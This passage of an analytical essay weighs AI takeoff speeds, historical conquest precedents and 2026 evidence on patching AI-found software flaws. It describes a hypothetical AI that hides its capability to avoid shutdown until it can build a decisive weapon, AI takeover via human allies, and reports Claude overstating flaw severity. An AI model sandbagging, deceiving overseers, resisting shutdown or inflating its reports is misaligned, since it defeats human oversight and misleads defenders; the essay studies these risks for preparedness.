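Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can control such systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The break-in is evidence that control was harder than OpenAI expected. They say themselves that readers can accept their economic argument and still reject this one, because the two hardly overlap.

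### Yudkowsky's prediction of growth on trend

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend until an abrupt end, partly because regulation stops moderately better technology from changing the economy much. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so cutting that to an hour would save almost no time when approval took far longer. AI that could build houses cheaply wouldn't help where the law prevents building.

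*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, reports Yudkowsky's view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. A hostile superintelligence could act without the government permission that a manufacturer needs to sell the car.

A deceptive AI could also keep output on trend by holding back. In the essay's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, it will get there in a year. If it also expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, it should spend that year pretending to be weaker. The economy would then get less from the AI than it could provide until it acted.

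Christiano answered the point about regulation by listing things AI could help make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He agreed that some places might refuse to build them but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. They disagree about something observable, but Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet about it because he would win only if a catastrophe came first.

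Christiano also expected competition to produce valuable precursors. He argued that if one investor can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have spent half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would radically transform the world, and made enormous profits in between. This is a reasonable account of what investors would try to do. But six months of enormous profits for one company is far less than a four-year doubling of world output, so the argument supports gradual growth in capability better than it supports the output rule.

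This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether weaker versions of a technology are usually useful. Yudkowsky pointed to humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains, though only humans build nuclear power stations. About seven million years of evolution separate the two. If the 500 million years of animal evolution corresponded to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years would last only about a year, and a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy in that time.

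Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will train AI to be useful and will find any easy improvement early. The Astral Codex Ten essay accepts this reply, which does greatly weaken the analogy. Regulatory obstacles would remain, however, because a company can train a very useful system that nobody may legally use.

In his one large concession, Christiano said he thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day become willing. World growth of a little over 3% in 2026 is compatible with either man's view. A year of 10% growth that wasn't a recovery from a slump would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

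### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo uses the European conquests as a historical case in which power changed hands before growth accelerated. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks non-Western societies had by then passed something like a point of no return. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. On that scale, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

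In an earlier essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a small force can start with a modest advantage and build on it. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Portugal was poorer than its rivals in Asia and had no obvious technological advantage over them, but Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed the plan by 1513.

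Smallpox and other infections devastated the Americas, which helped the conquerors a great deal, as did the local factions that joined Cortés and Francisco Pizarro to overthrow the existing rulers. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. The conquerors' dependence on allies may not weaken the comparison much either, since an AI could also find human allies.

A more serious objection is that growth had already changed by 1700. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* noted that Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Anyone with good records for the leading countries would have seen that something unusual was happening.

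Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and concluded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. The world figures that Davidson used also show an early acceleration, from average growth of 0.13% a year in the doubling that ended in 1500 to 0.31% in the next, which ended in 1820. Although growth more than doubled, it rose by less than a fifth of a percentage point, and nobody was compiling GDP in 1700. The conquests therefore show that power can shift before anyone would notice a change in growth, but not that it can shift without one.

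The comparison supports little beyond that. Kokotajlo himself wrote that such cases prove nothing about AI, and he had trouble saying what in this history would correspond to an AI turning against its makers.

### When capability jumps and its effects spread slowly

In the opposite mismatch from the *Takeoff speeds report*, capability rises quickly but obstacles to using it delay its effects for decades. Suppose developers take one year to build AI that will eventually raise world output eightfold, and that output would otherwise grow by 3% a year. The verdict then depends entirely on how long the gain takes to spread:

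| Time for the eightfold gain to spread | World growth per year | Verdict under Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 724% | Fast |
| 12 years | 22% | Slow |
| 30 years | 10% | None, because output never doubles within four years |

The AI is equally capable in all three rows. In the bottom row, people would see a very long boom and might reasonably think that AI was improving gradually. But a thief or an army that got around the obstacles could use the AI's full capability from the beginning, as could the AI itself. Thirty years of gradual growth would therefore not be evidence that people had that long to prepare.

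Such obstacles are a reason to expect small economic effects, but a commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* notes that they are no reason to expect capability to jump. Even the effects that spread may not appear in GDP. Philip Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can make copies of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other.

### Kokotajlo's five criteria

Kokotajlo proposed defining the speed of takeoff by what makes it safer or more dangerous. His definition covers what he calls the crucial period, the time leading up to the first major event that could become a point of no return. The more fully that period meets five conditions, the slower the takeoff:

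| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Warning shots | Smaller failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them |
| Heterogeneity | The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being versions of one model |
| Risk awareness | Many more people are much more worried about AI |
| Multipolarity | Many projects are making progress, instead of a few |
| Craziness | New technologies and events have already made the world strange and hard to predict |

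These conditions are more closely tied than output to the reasons people care about takeoff speed, and they needn't occur together. One project could be far ahead of the rest after many warnings, or dozens of projects could be about equally advanced while hardly anyone worried.

Kokotajlo accepted that this approach is less precise. He would rather work on making a relevant definition precise than use a precise definition of the wrong thing. But the imprecision causes disputes even about recent events. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). By Kokotajlo's definition, it was a warning shot only if it precedes something worse that people could have learned to prevent, and nobody can know that yet. Heterogeneity is also hard to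 judge when several companies have their own frontier models but run thousands of identical copies of each.

Kokotajlo's definition also has no rule for combining the conditions. Someone has to decide whether a takeoff with many warnings and one dominant company is slower than one with no warnings and ten equal companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the list was incomplete after a reader suggested adding how well the parties cooperate. None of the five conditions is a length of time, so a takeoff that met all of them would count as slow even if it were over in three months.

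The crucial period is the hardest part to apply, because people may not recognise the event that ends it at the time. Christiano's rule gives a clear answer, but too late to be much use. Kokotajlo's conditions can guide people earlier, but only if they track each condition separately, for instance by counting serious incidents or the developers close to the frontier, without waiting to learn whether the crucial period has begun.

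## How much time a slow takeoff leaves for building defences

People can use a warning only if it leaves them enough time to act. The margin is what remains after they have done the work:

Margin = date the threat arrives − date of the warning − time the hardening work takes

The first two terms give the hardening time, which is how long defenders have, and the last term is how long they need to build the defences. If the margin is positive, the defences are ready before the threat arrives. The doubling time of world output matters only if it provides the warning or changes how long the defences take to build.

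### A slow takeoff with late defences

The following timeline is an illustration, not a forecast:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI that could raise growth is running inside a laboratory |
| 12 | A dangerous capability, such as breaking into most computer systems, exists in the laboratory |
| 18 | World growth rises from 3% to 19% a year and stays there for four years |
| 24 | Hostile actors have the dangerous capability |
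| 66 | World output completes a four-year doubling |

If the first one-year doubling starts after month 66, this takeoff is slow by definition.

Suppose hardening takes 18 months, and governments wait for two quarters of very fast growth before they act. The second quarter ends at month 24, and the first estimate of its growth comes out a month later. Work that starts at month 25 ends at month 43, which is 19 months after hostile actors get the capability, so the margin is −19 months. The doubling of output that classifies the takeoff as slow finishes later still, three and a half years after hostile actors get the capability.

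Now suppose that defenders start work at month 3, when the laboratory's test results give a warning. The defences are ready at month 21, with three months to spare. But the dangerous capability doesn't exist until month 12, so defenders would have to act on a forecast. They would have to start by month 6 to finish in time. If they waited for the laboratory to announce at month 12 that it had the capability, they would finish six months late.

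The next table changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Margin with the GDP warning | Margin with the capability warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19 months | +3 months |
| Everyone sees faster growth the moment it starts | −12 | +3 |
| Hardening takes 6 months | −7 | +15 |
| Growth rises at month 0 | −1 | +3 |
| Growth rises at month 6 and hardening takes 9 months | +2 | +12 |
| Hostile actors get the capability at month 48 | +5 | +27 |

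Perfect statistics would remove only seven of the 19 months. Most of the delay arises because growth picks up after the dangerous capability exists. For the GDP warning to be early enough, growth has to pick up before the threat arrives by at least seven months plus the time needed for hardening, or 25 months in the original example. That could happen if AI transforms ordinary work long before it becomes dangerous, as Erdil and Barnett expect, or if hostile actors need years to carry out the threat.

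The example also favours the GDP warning, because growth jumps straight to 19% and a gradual rise would take longer to confirm. But a capability warning is more likely to be a false alarm, since test scores can rise without the expected danger. The harm from a false alarm depends on the defence. Repairing software is useful even if the threat never comes, but closing an industry unnecessarily is very expensive.

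### Calendar time and economic doublings

A reader who replied to Christiano's 2018 post suggested asking separately how many calendar years and how many economic doublings people have to solve hard alignment problems. Someone who expects growth to accelerate sharply might think that people have very few years but several doublings, which is a "fast" takeoff by the first measure and a "slow" one by the second.

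The two ways of counting give very different answers for the same project:

| World growth per year | Doublings during an 18-month project | Length of the project if it always takes 0.064 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.064 | 18 months |
| 19% | 0.38 | 3 months |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3 weeks |

Counting in doublings makes sense for work that speeds up along with the economy. If factories make servers six times as fast, a country can get the number it needs in a sixth of the time. Some work takes as long in a boom as in a slump, such as watching for a year to see whether a vaccine's protection lasts, so it makes sense to count that time by the calendar.

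Christiano warned in his post that a slow takeoff would still take only a few years and that people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared in advance. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski down. Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and guessed that superintelligence would follow within one to 12 months. A defence project that takes 18 months could be finished in the first period but not in the second.

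### Which defensive work AI speeds up

In the slow takeoff that Christiano expects, defenders would have strong AI too, and might work much faster than they do today. But even if hardening took three months instead of 18, the GDP warning in the original example would still come too late, because it comes a month after the threat. Defences would be ready at month 28, four months late.

AI speeds up the threat as well as the defences against it. If AI research, theft of models and defensive work all went six times as fast, the gap between defences being ready and the threat arriving would be a sixth as long, but defences that would have been late would still be late. Faster progress improves safety in this respect only if defence speeds up more than the threat does.

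Whether it does depends on which steps AI can shorten. Suppose the 18 months consist of repairing software, and AI makes finding flaws and writing fixes ten times faster:

| Step | Months before | Months after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws | 5 | 0.5 |
| Confirming that they are real | 2 | 2 |
| Writing fixes | 3 | 0.3 |
| Testing and releasing the fixes | 2 | 2 |
| Installing them | 6 | 6 |
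| Total | 18 | 10.8 |

These durations are invented, but the same pattern limits researchers' productivity. Making two steps ten times faster shortens the whole job by only 40%. With the GDP warning, defences would still be about a year late. The table is also based on a fixed number of flaws. If AI finds ten times as many, people will have ten times as many flaws to confirm and fixes to test and install, and those steps could take longer than before.

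There is good evidence from 2026 about most of these steps. Finding flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Writing a correct fix has been harder to automate. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, often because they closed only some routes or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Both were behind the frontier by December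 2026 and the flaws were unusually hard, so later models probably do better, especially on ordinary flaws. Even so, a skilled engineer is still useful because a bad fix can be worse than none if the owner believes the problem is gone.

Installing patches depends on everyone who runs the software. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. The data are from February 2026 and cover the two previous years, so they mostly predate the strongest models. But old flaws were still a problem in September, when between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old, according to *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026).

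Attackers are much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

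If we count disclosure of a flaw as the warning, the first attack comes on day 3 and the median organisation has its defence in place on day 87, a margin of −84 days. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples. The first attack also doesn't hit every organisation with the flaw, and many go unharmed for those three months because nobody attacks them. Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, so attackers mostly reached this speed without it.

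### Anthropic's backlog of reported flaws

The largest public record of AI-assisted repair comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws found in these scans and counted 217 marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

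The number of actual repairs is higher. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported by 2 November, and its count is the better measure of progress in repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the harsh tone of its review.

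The May figures in Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, show how the backlog has changed:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month and doubled the share they had dealt with, but the backlog still tripled. At that rate of patching, clearing it would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller, because some of these reports are wrong and maintainers will reasonably decide to leave some real flaws alone.

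Most findings haven't reached a maintainer. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Each report requires someone to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and explain the problem to the maintainer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

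In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they could check themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This removes one bottleneck but leaves the checking to maintainers, who may have even less time for it.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is an example of how much work that can be. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 34 findings. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, and nine were still pending. That is far below a 94% success rate, but one project is a small sample, and the 94% applies only to findings that outside firms had reviewed.

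Claude also tends to exaggerate the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. When nearly every flaw is rated high, the ratings don't help a maintainer decide what to fix first.

### How many flaws attackers use

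Attackers so far use very few of the 4,458 flaws in the backlog, which makes its size less alarming. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 publicly listed flaws it credits to Anthropic. In a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) likewise find that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. Defenders who can identify that group need to fix only a small part of the backlog quickly.

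The wider figures are similar. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were recorded in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year. The share exploited must therefore have fallen. So far, the extra flaws had made more work for the people who repair software.

This evidence doesn't support the fear that attackers would immediately exploit most of the vulnerabilities AI can find. But low exploitation in 2026 is weak evidence about 2027, because most attackers didn't yet have the best models. According to the Moody's report that Poireault describes, high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models are among the barriers that still limit large automated attacks, and its analysts expected those barriers to be temporary.

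### Where defence kept up

Companies that own their software did much better than volunteers. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mozilla's Firefox 150 included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to the small technology site devtake. Microsoft broke its record for security updates three months in a row. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes none of these repairs, so it leaves out the defenders who had the most help.

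These companies have paid engineers who know the code, and they control when a fix goes out. The Next Web reported that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches. That schedule change cuts the average wait for a finished fix from about six weeks to about two, and it didn't require a better model.

Careful checking can also work on a small scale. KIberblick runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The checking takes time, which limits how many flaws the same people can report.

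### The PHP repairs of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Amazon had detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before anyone could install a fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

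InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many site owners weren't ready to install the update and spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) records that some took their sites offline until they could patch them. This defence is crude, but it takes minutes and can protect a site until a better one is ready. PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and PHP also runs inside old routers and other devices whose owners may not know it is there.

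The feared wave of attacks hadn't come by the end of October. Whittaker (2026) called mass hacks "largely averted" in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. The security practitioner Sanabria thought this was partly luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster can't settle that, because the alarm was also why so many people patched quickly.

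The earlier history matters more for takeoff. Researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team using AI built working attacks. Defenders had a negative margin counting from October, but two years counting from 2024. They didn't use those two years because the bugs didn't look dangerous given what attackers could do then. A forecast that AI would soon turn such bugs into working attacks would have given the maintainers a reason to go back through the old lists, but they could not have got that forecast from GDP figures.

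### How soon open-weight models catch up

The worked example assumes that hostile actors get a dangerous capability 12 months after the laboratory does. They can steal a model, get around a public model's safeguards, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't cut off a criminal's access or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

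Poireault cites an estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in their ability to attack computer systems. The estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The gap had previously been six to ten months. With a four-to-seven-month gap, hostile actors in the example would have the capability between months 16 and 19. The capability warning at month 3 would come two to five months too late. The GDP warning would come at least 24 months too late, and with a four-month gap the threat would arrive before growth began to rise.

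The gap may be longer if it is counted from a model's first use inside the laboratory. Mythos Preview was in internal use for about 15 weeks before the public got a model of its class. Adding those weeks makes the gap roughly 7.5 to 10.5 months. The threat would then arrive between months 19.5 and 22.5, and the capability warning's margin would be between −1.5 and +1.5 months. A one-year gap is therefore an optimistic assumption for attacks on software in 2026.

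Attacks may not begin as soon as an open-weight model is released, because running a large model costs money and attackers have to learn to use it. These delays help defenders, but the cost of running a model of any given ability is falling quickly. The four to seven months before the open-weight model arrives are long enough for some defences. An organisation that takes the median 87 days to patch could install an existing fix in that time. If someone first had to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix, the organisation could patch in time only if each of those steps was very quick.

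### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argued against trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. A government can monitor a few enormous computing centres, but if the same ability later fits on a good gaming computer, the government would have to watch everyone who owns one. Toner compares this to a world where making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land becomes a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

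Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer, corresponding to the first two terms of the margin. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, would delay the threat, and better forecasts would give defenders an earlier warning. Defenders can also shorten the work, which is the third term, for example by listing in advance which of their machines run PHP. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, alongside efforts to limit its spread.

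The best use of the time depends on the threat. Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and similar systems rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. The measures take very different amounts of time, so a buffer long enough to build a stockpile could be too short to rework a power grid's security.

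Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April, was an adaptation buffer in practice because it gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. If the UK institute's estimate of four to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, the buffer would have lasted until some time between early August and early November. When Anthropic updated its figures on 2 November, near the end of that range, 88% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched.

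Toner accepts that buffers may fail if AI advances very quickly, because several new threats could arrive at once during economic and political turmoil. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and hardening against each took 18 months, defenders would be working on three at once, probably with many of the same people. A buffer can also disappear if someone discovers a technique that makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Nobody can recall those models, so defenders would have no advance warning of the threat.

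Toner doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that act against people on their own. The buffer exists because a capability takes time to spread from the laboratory to someone who would misuse it, but a misaligned system in internal deployment is already in the laboratory. In the worked example, such a system would have the dangerous capability at month 12, nine months before defenders who started at month 3 were ready.
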